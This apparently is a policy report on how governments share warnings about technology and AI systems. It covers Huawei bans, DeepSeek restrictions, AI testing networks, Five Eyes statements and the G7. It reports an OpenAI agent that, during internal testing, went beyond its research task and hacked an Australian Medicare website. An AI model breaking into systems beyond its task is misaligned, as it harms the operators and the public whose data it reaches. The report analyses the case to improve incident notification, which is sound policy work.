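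Australia imposed its ban before Pompeo made his threats, so the threats cannot explain it. China denounced the ban and bought fewer Australian goods. Krolikowski and Hall think this reaction may have made other governments more careful about how they announced their decisions.

Hungary went ahead with Huawei despite belonging to NATO. Turkey, another NATO member, increasingly did the same, and the Turkish operator Türk Telekom signed a 5G memorandum with the company in March 2022.

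Germany is harder to classify. It kept using Huawei equipment for years after the warnings. The 2024 deal described in ABC News' *Germany to bar Chinese companies' components from core parts* largely left out base stations, the equipment that connects phones to the network. In June 2026 a member of the Bundestag said nearly 60 per cent of Deutsche Telekom's base stations used Chinese technology, according to a Deutsche Welle report in 聯合新聞網's *德國總理梅爾茨：德國電信網絡中安全戰略為優先考量* (2026). The network regulator now wants to classify all base station functions as critical, which could lead to much wider bans, but the operators object.

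Germany still hasn't finished making its decision on Huawei in 2026, so it would be odd to credit American diplomats of 2019 with it. Germany also has two reasons that don't depend on American pressure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Germans warier of depending on an authoritarian supplier, and Nancy Faeser, the interior minister who announced the 2024 deal, said that "unlike in the past" Germany must avoid one-sided dependencies. Friedrich Merz, the current chancellor, adds that China largely shuts European companies out of its own networks.

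### Britain changes its mind

Britain is the most useful case because its technical advisers published their reasoning before and after the change. By January 2020 ministers had heard the American arguments and Pompeo's threat. They also had unusually good access to the product, because a Huawei-owned centre in Oxfordshire had examined the company's equipment under British oversight since 2010. The centre's oversight board complained in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance. Still, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on the subject, advised that operators could use some Huawei equipment within limits (NCSC 2020), and the government accepted this advice rather than impose the ban that the Americans wanted.

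American sanctions on Huawei had at first mostly covered products with more than 25 per cent American content, and Huawei had coped by stockpiling parts and designing its own chips. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that Huawei had designed if the manufacturer used controlled American technology to make them, regardless of how much American content the chips contained. Almost every advanced manufacturer uses such technology, so Huawei was about to lose its supply of the processors it designed.

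The NCSC saw two options for Huawei. It could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but fitting new components into old designs is risky, and British inspectors already had a low opinion of Huawei's software engineering. It could also try to build chips without American technology, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Either way, Britain would be buying equipment that nobody had much experience with. The rule also seemed to stop Huawei from sending designs and software to the Oxfordshire centre, which would make inspection impossible. The NCSC concluded that its January advice no longer held.

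The NCSC changed its advice because American sanctions had changed Huawei's product. It did not say that the Americans had been right about Chinese law or spying, so this was not persuasion in the ordinary sense. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) presents the ban as a response to the sanctions, and its *Draft Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* refers to the American rule changes in the legal text.

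But the rule doesn't fully explain ministers' decisions. The NCSC found that it did not affect the maintenance of equipment already installed, though later sanctions might. Ministers still ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. They were more lenient on fibre broadband, where the rule also affected Huawei's products, and gave operators up to two years just to stop buying them.

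Parliament probably accounts for much of the difference. In spring 2020, 38 Conservative members backed an amendment to exclude Huawei by 2023. It failed, but by May the rebels and their supporters numbered 50, enough to defeat the government. According to minutes that later leaked, Boris Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist that year, "We are caught," and cited both American and parliamentary concerns. He said some of the members were Atlanticists, while others were angry about Covid, Hong Kong or human rights.

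The Council on Foreign Relations rightly counted the reversal as a win for the Trump administration. Krolikowski and Hall argue that Johnson's government presented a political choice as a technical necessity so that it could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no alternative. They seem right about the presentation, but the rule was not necessarily just an excuse, since the loss of inspection alone would have made the January policy unworkable. Most likely, Parliament would have forced a tougher policy eventually, and the rule determined the timing and gave ministers a reason they could publish. American diplomats may have helped by supplying the rebels with arguments, but there is no good evidence of how much this mattered.

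Besides the chip rule, the United States used its review of the merger between T-Mobile and Sprint to make their parent companies, Deutsche Telekom and Softbank, remove Huawei equipment from their networks abroad, according to Lawfare. Deutsche Telekom still has a lot of Chinese equipment in Germany, so either the condition was narrower than it sounds or the company has been very slow to comply.

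### Comparing seventy countries

Christie and colleagues scored the 70 states in their study from 1 (full use of Huawei) to 4 (a full ban), using news reports up to 15 October 2021. Eighteen states scored 1, 23 scored 2, and another 23 scored 3. They then used ordered logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes, to see which features of a country were associated with a higher score.

The number of US troops in a country is the best predictor of how it treats Huawei. In the model, a country with the fewest troops has a 44 per cent chance of using Huawei freely and a 2 per cent chance of banning it. For a country with the most troops, the chances are 5 and 25 per cent. Buying American weapons has a similar but smaller effect, and a formal alliance or partnership has a weaker one still. Countries that import a lot from China are somewhat friendlier to Huawei. Trade with the United States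 and distance from Beijing make no difference.

The study concludes that states which depend on the United States for their security tend to do as it asks. This fits Pompeo's choice of threat, but it doesn't prove that the campaign worked, for two reasons. First, a state could score 3 just for signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, as Bulgaria did in October 2020, so the score partly measures agreement with Washington, which is what the study is trying to explain. Second, countries that host American troops often do so because they already fear the same adversaries as the United States, so they might have distrusted Huawei even without American lobbying.

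South Korea and Sweden are exceptions. South Korea hosts a large American force but scored only 2. Sweden is home to Ericsson, one of Huawei's main competitors, and banned Huawei before joining NATO.

Krolikowski and Hall compare only Japan, Britain and Germany, but in much more detail. They chose the cases to develop the idea of a "non-decision decision", in which a government shuts Huawei out without clearly saying so. They say their design cannot isolate the effect of American pressure. In December 2018 Japan told ministries to consider security risks when buying equipment, and the major mobile operators soon announced that they would not use Huawei for 5G. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe insisted that the policy targeted no company and was not a response to an American demand.

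He may have been telling the truth. But a government that wants to avoid Chinese retaliation has a strong reason to deny American influence, whether or not there was any, so official explanations are weak evidence of whether the United States influenced a decision. An explanation that doesn't mention American influence is even weaker evidence than one that denies it.

### DeepSeek: bans before the warning

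DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in January 2025, and governments reacted within days. Italy's data protection authority acted against the company at the end of that month, saying it had not properly explained what it did with Italians' data. In early February, Taiwan and Australia barred the chatbot from government systems for security reasons. South Korean ministries blocked it the same month, and the country's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended. The Czech government followed in July. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) also lists restrictions on officials in Belgium, Canada, India and the Netherlands.

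The United States restricted DeepSeek in stages. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, a defence agency blocked it in January 2025, the Commerce Department told its staff not to use it that March, and Congress restricted it on intelligence systems late in the year. The Department of Homeland Security did not order all civilian agencies to remove it until 26 July 2026, and did not publish the order until October. American diplomats were warning other countries about DeepSeek three months before their own government had a general ban for civilian agencies, including the State Department.

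The laws behind these measures differ in scope. A data protection authority can act for the whole public, but only against a service that handles personal data. Rules on government devices protect only officials. The American order is a procurement measure based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and does not restrict private use, as TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products* explains. It covers more software than most such measures because it includes other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. It also applies to contractors, according to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

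The early bans came before the April 2026 cable, so it can't have caused them. Governments mostly cited data privacy, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), whereas the cable was about copying American models and stripping out their safeguards. Even the Homeland Security notice, at least in the passages that news reports quote, concerns Chinese access to data, the tracking of users, and possible malware. If the department that polices American civilian networks didn't base its ban on the copying of American models, it would be surprising if many foreign ones did.

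Press accounts of the allied restrictions do not mention an American warning. As with Japan, this is weak evidence that a warning played no part, because a legal order has to state a ground that the law recognises, and an American request is not one. Britain could cite the chip rule in its draft direction because the rule had changed the equipment, whereas a warning makes no such change for a regulator to cite.

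The governments that acted against DeepSeek within a few weeks of each other in February 2025 were probably responding to the same events rather than joining a coordinated campaign. All of them had just watched its chatbot reach the top of the app charts, and all could read the same privacy policy. The Huawei campaign may still have influenced them more slowly. By 2025 officials in many capitals had spent years hearing that Chinese law gives Beijing access to whatever Chinese companies hold, which is the argument the American order uses against DeepSeek. The campaign may have made that argument familiar, though security agencies in Australia and elsewhere had reached it on their own.

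### After the April cable

The clearest new restriction since April is the American one. No allied government seems to have announced a ban citing the cable. Meanwhile, people still use the models. Dawn reported in April that they were consistently among the most used on international platforms for open models, and Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* reported in October that the free chatbot was among the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. American companies such as Snowflake and Vercel offer DeepSeek's models in their own services, largely because the models are cheap. A foreign official who hears the warning could fairly ask why American companies still offer them.

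A ministry could quietly stop using DeepSeek without affecting a download chart, so DeepSeek's popularity with the public doesn't show that the diplomats failed. It does show how little a Huawei-style ban would achieve. An operator can count and remove its Huawei base stations, but anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and run them on a computer in Rotterdam. Running them there keeps the data away from China and leaves a privacy regulator with much less to object to, but the safety problem the State Department described, if it is real, would remain. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at Exabeam, told ITPro that the American order already raises "significant questions" about how to trace which software contains the models.

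### What would show influence

The best evidence of American influence would be a government that changed its assessment after an American briefing when nothing else had changed. Showing this would require the government's advice from before and after, as with the NCSC, and the date of the briefing. It would also help if an ally adopted an argument it had not used before. For example, if a Dutch or Japanese order restricted DeepSeek because distillation had removed its safeguards, the American warning would be a likely source, though the agency might have tested the model itself.

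Comparing countries would be harder. The cable went to posts around the world on the same day, so there is no obvious group of governments that heard nothing. But embassies surely differed in how soon they delivered the message, to whom, and with what evidence. If governments that got an early, senior-level briefing restricted DeepSeek more often than similar governments that got a paper from a junior officer, that would be some evidence that the briefings mattered, provided the embassies had not given the best briefings to the friendliest hosts. The State Department's reporting cables could settle much of this, but they are secret. In the Huawei case, the frankest account of what influenced a British government came from Lister's conversation with a lobbyist, and the press did not get the minutes until 2022.

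## Sharing technical findings and warnings about AI systems

British ministers could explain their decisions on Huawei because their own technical agency had inspected the equipment and published its reasoning. Governments seldom have such direct evidence about AI models, because the company that built a model, or an institute in one country, does most of the testing and everyone else depends on what the testers share. A finding can reach an allied government through intelligence agencies, a public advisory from cyber agencies, an agreement between AI institutes, or a notice from the company.

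### From a test to a minister

Developers usually test their own models first and most thoroughly. They hold the logs, and in many countries they decide whom to tell about a problem. Government institutes get access to unreleased models mostly under voluntary agreements. The American institute signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had tested before its release.

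An institute normally writes its own report, but the report may describe an unreleased model or a way around its safeguards, and the company will regard both as confidential. Companies and governments have published little of their testing agreements, so outsiders don't know how much institutes may share with each other without the company's permission. Open models avoid most of this problem. For example, British testers who find a weakness in a DeepSeek model can tell their Canadian counterparts without DeepSeek's permission.

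Intelligence agencies also have their own rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. If the Americans tell the British which hackers are using a model, the British can't pass this on to Norway without asking. Officials often get around the rule by writing a second version that leaves out the source.

Suppose British testers find that an unreleased American model can break into software that water companies use. They would repeat the test, then tell the developer so that it could fix the model. Britain's cyber agency would want to know which water companies run the software. The minister would probably get a page on what the model can do, how sure the testers are and what needs a decision. Before telling the Australian government, officials would have to remove any intelligence and either get the developer's consent or remove its confidential details. The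 Australians might receive a judgement with very little of the evidence behind it.

Governments that receive an ally's test results might also find that the test addressed a different question from their own. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators who are short of time or money to decide first which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This is sensible advice, but a test designed to help Britain decide whether to warn its water companies may not help Norway decide whether to buy the model.

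### What each channel can carry

Governments can use intelligence channels to share the most sensitive material, such as who is attacking whom and how that was discovered. Few people can read it, and a tester without a security clearance may never learn that it exists. Because of this secrecy, very little is public about how often governments share AI findings this way.

By contrast, anyone can read and act on cyber agencies' advisories, but the agencies have to leave out whatever would help an attacker or expose a source. An advisory's signatories also show which governments were willing to endorse it. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies published an advisory accusing China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a charge the State Department had circulated worldwide in April. The announcement by the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency,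 lists the FBI and the cyber agency CISA as co-authors but no foreign agency. Allies may have had nothing to add, since the model developers and the evidence are American, but an allied signature would have helped American diplomats more than another American one.

Agreements between AI institutes mostly cover testing methods and general knowledge of what models can do. Notices from companies draw on the most direct knowledge of the facts and usually come first, but the company chooses who receives them. In Australia, the company alone still decides whether to disclose an intrusion by an AI agent, as *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends points out.

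### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, six officials from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement addressed mainly to company boards and executives. They claim that frontier models will exceed what industry expects and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They also say that AI makes attacks faster and leaves less time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by an attacker.

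The agencies give no evidence for these claims. They may well have seen good evidence, and they could hardly have published the secret part of it, but they name no model, test or incident that a sceptical reader could check, so readers have to take the word "months" on trust.

The advice is easier to judge. The agencies ask organisations to:

1. disconnect systems that don't need to face the internet;
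2. install security updates faster;
3. replace software that its maker no longer supports;
4. limit who can get into critical systems;
5. rehearse their response to a breach.

They also recommend using AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier. They concede that the five actions "are not new". This is a strength of the advice, because an organisation that follows it will be better off even if the forecast is wrong.

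The governments themselves commit to almost nothing. The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and call the way they share threat information critical, but they don't promise to share more information, share it sooner, or share it with anyone else. Berger quotes a similar complaint from that day's Financial Times, which said the agencies had not made clear what Western governments were doing to make their own countries safer.

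### The ministers' communiqué of August 2026

Two months later, the interior and security ministers of the same five countries met in Sydney. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said they had talked mostly about how quickly AI was making it easier to do harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. The communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2024) already had a section on the national security risks of AI. The UK government published the communiqué from the Sydney meeting, *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), on 28 August.

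AI may have dominated the talks, but the AI section of the communiqué from the Five Country Ministerial (2026) is only three paragraphs long. The ministers say AI can bring prosperity and better public services but threatens national security "when used by malicious actors". They give no advice to companies or the public in this section, unlike the cyber agencies in June.

The ministers undertook to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for cyber security. The United States agreed to this about two months after it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, so the other four governments probably cared about the wording. The ministers only "discussed" which characteristics of a model call for more government scrutiny. They also shared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearsed an AI emergency.

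A list of such characteristics would have been the most useful thing in the communiqué. Testers in five countries could have looked for the same warning signs, and each government would have understood what the others' findings meant. The ministers probably didn't agree on a list in two days, though they may have one and have kept it secret.

The phrase about malicious actors also overlooks that an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can break into a computer without anyone telling it to. Two weeks before the meeting, OpenAI had discovered that one of its agents had done this to the host government.

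### The International Network and its joint tests

Government testers have their own forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members said the new name reflected their focus on the science of testing. The change probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

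The Network has run three joint testing exercises. For the pilot, in late 2024, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented things not in a text it had been given. They recorded their settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

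These settings can change a test's conclusion. If one tester cuts answers off after a hundred words and another lets the model reason for a thousand, the first may report that the model can't solve a problem and the second that it can. Two ministers would then receive contradictory briefings about the same model, and each might suspect the other side of a political motive.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant. The testers gave two open models prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. The safeguards worked somewhat less well in languages other than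 English. When the testers used an AI model to mark the answers, its marks did not always match those of human speakers of the language. A government that relied on automatic marking in a language its testers can't read could therefore misjudge a model's safety.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise provides little evidence about which agents are dangerous.

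Members have since started to turn this experience into common guidance. They first published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, which NIST, the American standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first best-practice document for independent evaluators. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and deciding what to record. AISI reports that members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

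This work makes it more likely that a British finding will convince a Korean official. But the Network's published work is about methods, mostly tested on models that anyone can download. There is no public sign that members have agreed to alert each other when one finds something alarming in an unreleased model.

### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Two governments can cooperate more closely than a ten-member group can. Britain announced a renewed AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026 and signed a statement of intent with Norway on 12 November. The main clauses are in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

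| Subject | UK and Canada | UK and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive reports | Will improve sharing, including through Five Eyes channels | No clause |
| What advanced models can do, and their risks | Will set up regular exchanges | Will explore exchanging knowledge |
| Testing methods | Will set up regular exchanges | Will explore sharing best practice, with the cyber agencies involved |
| Coordinated tests of models | Will explore | No specific clause, only "other opportunities for practical cooperation" to explore |
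| Staff exchanges | Will explore | No clause |
| Standards | Will work together on compatible AI security standards | Will explore closer dialogue on governance, including standards |
| Preparing society for AI risks | Will share lessons | No clause |
| Computing infrastructure and military AI | No clause | Will explore |
| Legal effect | No clause | Creates no rights or obligations |

In the Norwegian statement, the ministers promised to stay in regular contact but only "committed to explore" everything else. They also made any cooperation subject to each country's laws, policies and available resources. The statement still has value because Norway isn't a member of the International Network or the Five Eyes, so its testers are starting with fewer links to Britain's. They now have named counterparts and two ministries responsible for keeping the work going.

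Canada and Britain have cooperated on AI testing since 2024 and have shared intelligence for much longer. Their promise to use Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting" is one of the few public signs that governments share AI findings through those channels. But even these two governments have only committed to explore testing models together, while the British and American institutes had already tested models together in 2024. Agreeing to discuss results seems much easier than agreeing to produce them jointly, probably because joint tests require staff, clearances and the developer's consent.

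Neither text requires one government to tell the other about an incident or sets a deadline for doing so. Ministers agreed to both texts after the Australian prime minister complained to the international press about a notification that took 84 days.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal tests, an agent broke into a website run by the Australian agency Services Australia. The site has statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened from nearly a hundred pages of emails and text messages that ministers later released. The dates below are in Australian time, but in universal time and most foreign reports, the breach happened on 18 June.

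| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Asked to research medical spending, the agent fails to get private data from a national health institute, then hacks the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
| Early September | Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
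| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | The agency's security team starts to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | The team confirms it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
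| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |

The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and left a small test file on the server. The agent was an internal version that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

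Albanese called the delay and the choice of a public mailbox unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But the company could have told the Australian government in August that it was investigating a possible intrusion, and Services Australia needed only a few days to confirm the flaw once it started. Altman met Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and could have told him then if he already knew.

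OpenAI was responsible for only part of the three-month delay between the breach and the call to the prime minister's office. The company took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done and about four more to send the email, and another nine days passed inside the Australian government. A law requiring companies to report at once would have addressed only the four weeks before the email. Services Australia had also failed to notice the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would look at why.

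### Which channels existed, and who else knew

Australia was about as well connected as a government can be. It belonged to the Five Eyes and the International Network, and had its own AI institute. The head of its cyber agency signed the Five Eyes warning three days after the agent broke in, and its ministers hosted the Sydney meeting two weeks after OpenAI found out. These connections didn't help, because the only people who knew about the breach worked for a private company, and no government had told that company whom to contact.

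OpenAI said it had also notified "the organizations", and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) lists three more Australian bodies that the agent may have affected: the national health institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. From 15 September the Australian Signals Directorate could have warned its Five Eyes partners through links it uses every day. There seems to be no public record that it did, or that Washington had heard about the breach before Canberra. Albanese complained to Altman himself, and the public part of the dispute was between the prime minister and the chief executive. One might also expect the two foreign ministries to speak when one ally's company intrudes on another ally's computers, and perhaps they did.

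Other governments had good reasons to want to know. The same agent, or another on a similar task, might have tried the health statistics sites of Canada or New Zealand. Any government running the same reporting software might have had the same flaw in its system.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. The review proposed only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. Ministers plan to go further, with a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The duty isn't law yet, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent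 breached government website* presents it as settled. The government intends to legislate in 2027, and the length of the deadline is still unclear. Under the announced plan, companies would report to the Australian government. The EU's AI Act already places a similar duty on developers of the most capable models, but those reports go to the EU and its members' national authorities.

### What a shared notice would need to contain

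States already have a model for warning each other about accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to immediately tell any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. Members of the supplier groups for sensitive exports also notify each other when they refuse a sale. For AI, governments made a pledge on early warning in the Paris Declaration, and in 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports, mainly to make them comparable across countries.

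OpenAI's email is a useful draft to improve on. In the passages that Information Age quotes, the company explained how the model had got in, what it had read and what the company believed it had not touched, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. That is more than many companies say about a breach. But the quoted passages give no date and identify the culprit only as "an OpenAI model". A notice for several governments would need at least:

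1. the time of the incident, in universal time, and the time of its discovery;
2. the model and version, whether the public can use it, and which safeguards were off;
3. the task it had, and where it went beyond that task;
4. the systems it reached or tried to reach, in every country;
5. the flaw it used and whether a fix exists;
6. what it read, changed or left behind;
7. what the company has not yet checked, and who holds the logs;
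8. who may see the notice, and until when they must keep it secret;
9. a person to call at any hour.

The fourth item turns a company's report into a matter between states, because a government can't warn an ally without knowing that the ally's systems were involved. The sender should send a first notice even if several of the other items are blank. If it has to fill them all in first, it will take a month to validate the facts, as OpenAI did.

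Where the notice goes matters as much as its contents. The email of 10 September sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and was then handled as an ordinary tip from the public. Each government would need one address that someone monitors overnight, and staff who know to send any message about an AI agent to the cyber agency and the AI institute at the same time.

### Objections to wider sharing

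Officials who handle secrets worry that a notice describing how an agent broke in will teach others to do the same. Canada's AI institute has suggested "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or tricks for defeating safeguards. The same approach could work for incidents, with the people who have to fix the flaw getting the details at once and everyone else getting an outline. Australia has been more cautious. It published the recommendations of its review but not the review itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Allies may have seen the full version.

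Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold incident reports than test results. Services Australia needed to know about a hole in its server, and that information reveals nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. Test results for an unreleased model, however, would show competitors what is coming and when. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents. They may have been sincere, since a law would also bind competitors that prefer to keep quiet, but OpenAI was in a weak position to object. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at the same inquiry to apologise and describe new internal controls, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

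Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak before the fix is ready helps attackers. Burke says the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, it is also a reason to tell allies quickly, because they have less time to protect themselves. An agreed publication date would help with both problems. Australian officials spent part of September worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and a date in the first email might have spared them that worry.

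Liability is the hardest of the four. A prompt and honest notice is close to a confession. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and it expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. But an Australian promise would not bind a prosecutor in Ottawa or Paris who received the same notice, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to object to sending it there. Governments could agree to use each other's notices only for defence and to gather their own evidence for any prosecution. Some careless companies would then escape punishment, but that may be acceptable if it means governments hear about the next breach within days.

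## Agreeing a common text in the G7

Governments have to agree on wording before they can use a common format for incident notices, a shared list of warning signs or a joint promise to test models before release. The G7 is one of the smaller groups where they can negotiate it. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no founding treaty and holds no votes. It can issue a joint statement only if every member accepts every sentence, and the statement is a political promise that no court can enforce.

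### From the first draft to the leaders

One member holds the presidency for a calendar year and runs the process. Its officials choose the themes, and its sherpa meets the other sherpas several times before the summit. Ministers for finance, foreign affairs, energy and digital technology hold their own meetings, which officials call the ministerial tracks, and often negotiate their own declarations. If digital ministers agree on a sentence in May, the sherpas can copy it into the leaders' text in June without renegotiating it.

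The presidency writes the first draft, which gives it an advantage because everyone else has to argue against wording already on the page. The other delegations send back changes, and the presidency puts square brackets around any words that someone objects to. Suppose a draft says that members "will require independent testing of frontier models before release". The American negotiator might bracket "require", the British one might offer "encourage", and the Japanese one might add "as appropriate". The sherpas go through the brackets one by one, and a delegation may give way on testing in return for a sentence about shipping. The sherpas delete what they can't settle or leave it to the leaders, who have little time for drafting.

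Agreeing a common text takes a lot of people. At the close of the 2026 G7 summit in Evian, Macron thanked sherpas and negotiators from his office, the foreign ministry and the economy ministry for several months of work on the texts (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*).

Leaders normally approve the text their sherpas have agreed, but they can still change their minds. In June 2018, President Trump withdrew his support for the Charlevoix summit communiqué by tweet, hours after Canada had published it. A presidency that can't get agreement can issue a chair's statement in its own name. The statement may describe most members' views, but no other member has accepted the wording.

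The leaders often end by giving ministers or officials a mandate, an instruction to continue the work after the summit. A useful mandate specifies who will do the work, what they should produce and by when.

### What unanimity costs and what it buys

Any member can block a sentence, so the most reluctant one largely decides how strong it is. Negotiators adjust that strength through their choice of verbs. In their Paris declaration of November 2026, the foreign ministers of the G7 (2026) "decided" to step up support for Ukraine's energy supply but only "discussed" increasing pressure on Russia's war economy. After Britain blamed Iran for involvement in an incident at RAF Fairford, a British air base, the ministers "recognized the United Kingdom's attribution". This gave Britain some support, but the ministers did not accuse Iran themselves.

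In return, every member finds it harder to disown the agreed text. An American Treasury official who wants to spend time on AI risks can point to a sentence that the president accepted, and a German counterpart can quote the same sentence to American officials. Other organisations can also build on the text without asking each government again what it thinks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that does policy research for mostly rich countries, did this with the G7's first substantial agreement on AI.

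### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders asked for the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. They gave ministers until the end of the year, and the ministers met the deadline.

Members disagreed about regulation. The EU was finishing a binding law on AI, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies. The G7 avoided this dispute by writing for developers rather than for governments. On 30 October 2023 the leaders published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, together with a code of conduct that turns the principles into more detailed actions. The code asks developers, among other things, to:

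- look for risks before and after they release a system;
- publish what the system can and cannot do;
- protect model weights against theft;
- help users recognise content made by AI;
- work towards sharing information about incidents, including with governments.

Both texts are voluntary and let each jurisdiction apply them in its own way, which probably made agreement possible. The European Commission could treat the code as a stopgap until its law took effect, while the US government could treat it as sufficient. In December the G7 added principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and published the package as a "comprehensive policy framework".

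During its G7 presidency in 2024, Italy worked with the OECD on a way to show who follows the voluntary code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a long questionnaire in which developers explain, among other things, how they assess risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-made content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Other developers faced no penalty for not taking part.

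Japan also wanted support from outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Its members support the principles and the code, though most had no part in writing either. Joining requires very little of a government, since the duties fall on companies.

The Medicare breach was a hard test of the clause on incidents. OpenAI had filed a report under the framework but still waited about a month before telling the Australian government. The delay arguably didn't break the code, which sets no deadline and doesn't say which office a company should contact. An auditor would not have helped much. The G7 would have had to write a more precise clause, and each added detail would have given some member another reason to object.

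In 2026 the Hiroshima process still exists, but the leaders seem to pay it less attention. Japan's communications ministry runs a website for it, where it has posted the declaration that G7 digital ministers adopted in May. But in his closing remarks at Evian, Macron did not mention Hiroshima and traced the group's work on AI back to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an older initiative that France and Canada backed and the OECD hosts. A French president has an obvious reason to prefer an initiative that France backed, so this is only weak evidence that the Hiroshima process has lost importance.

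### Canada and the turn to prosperity

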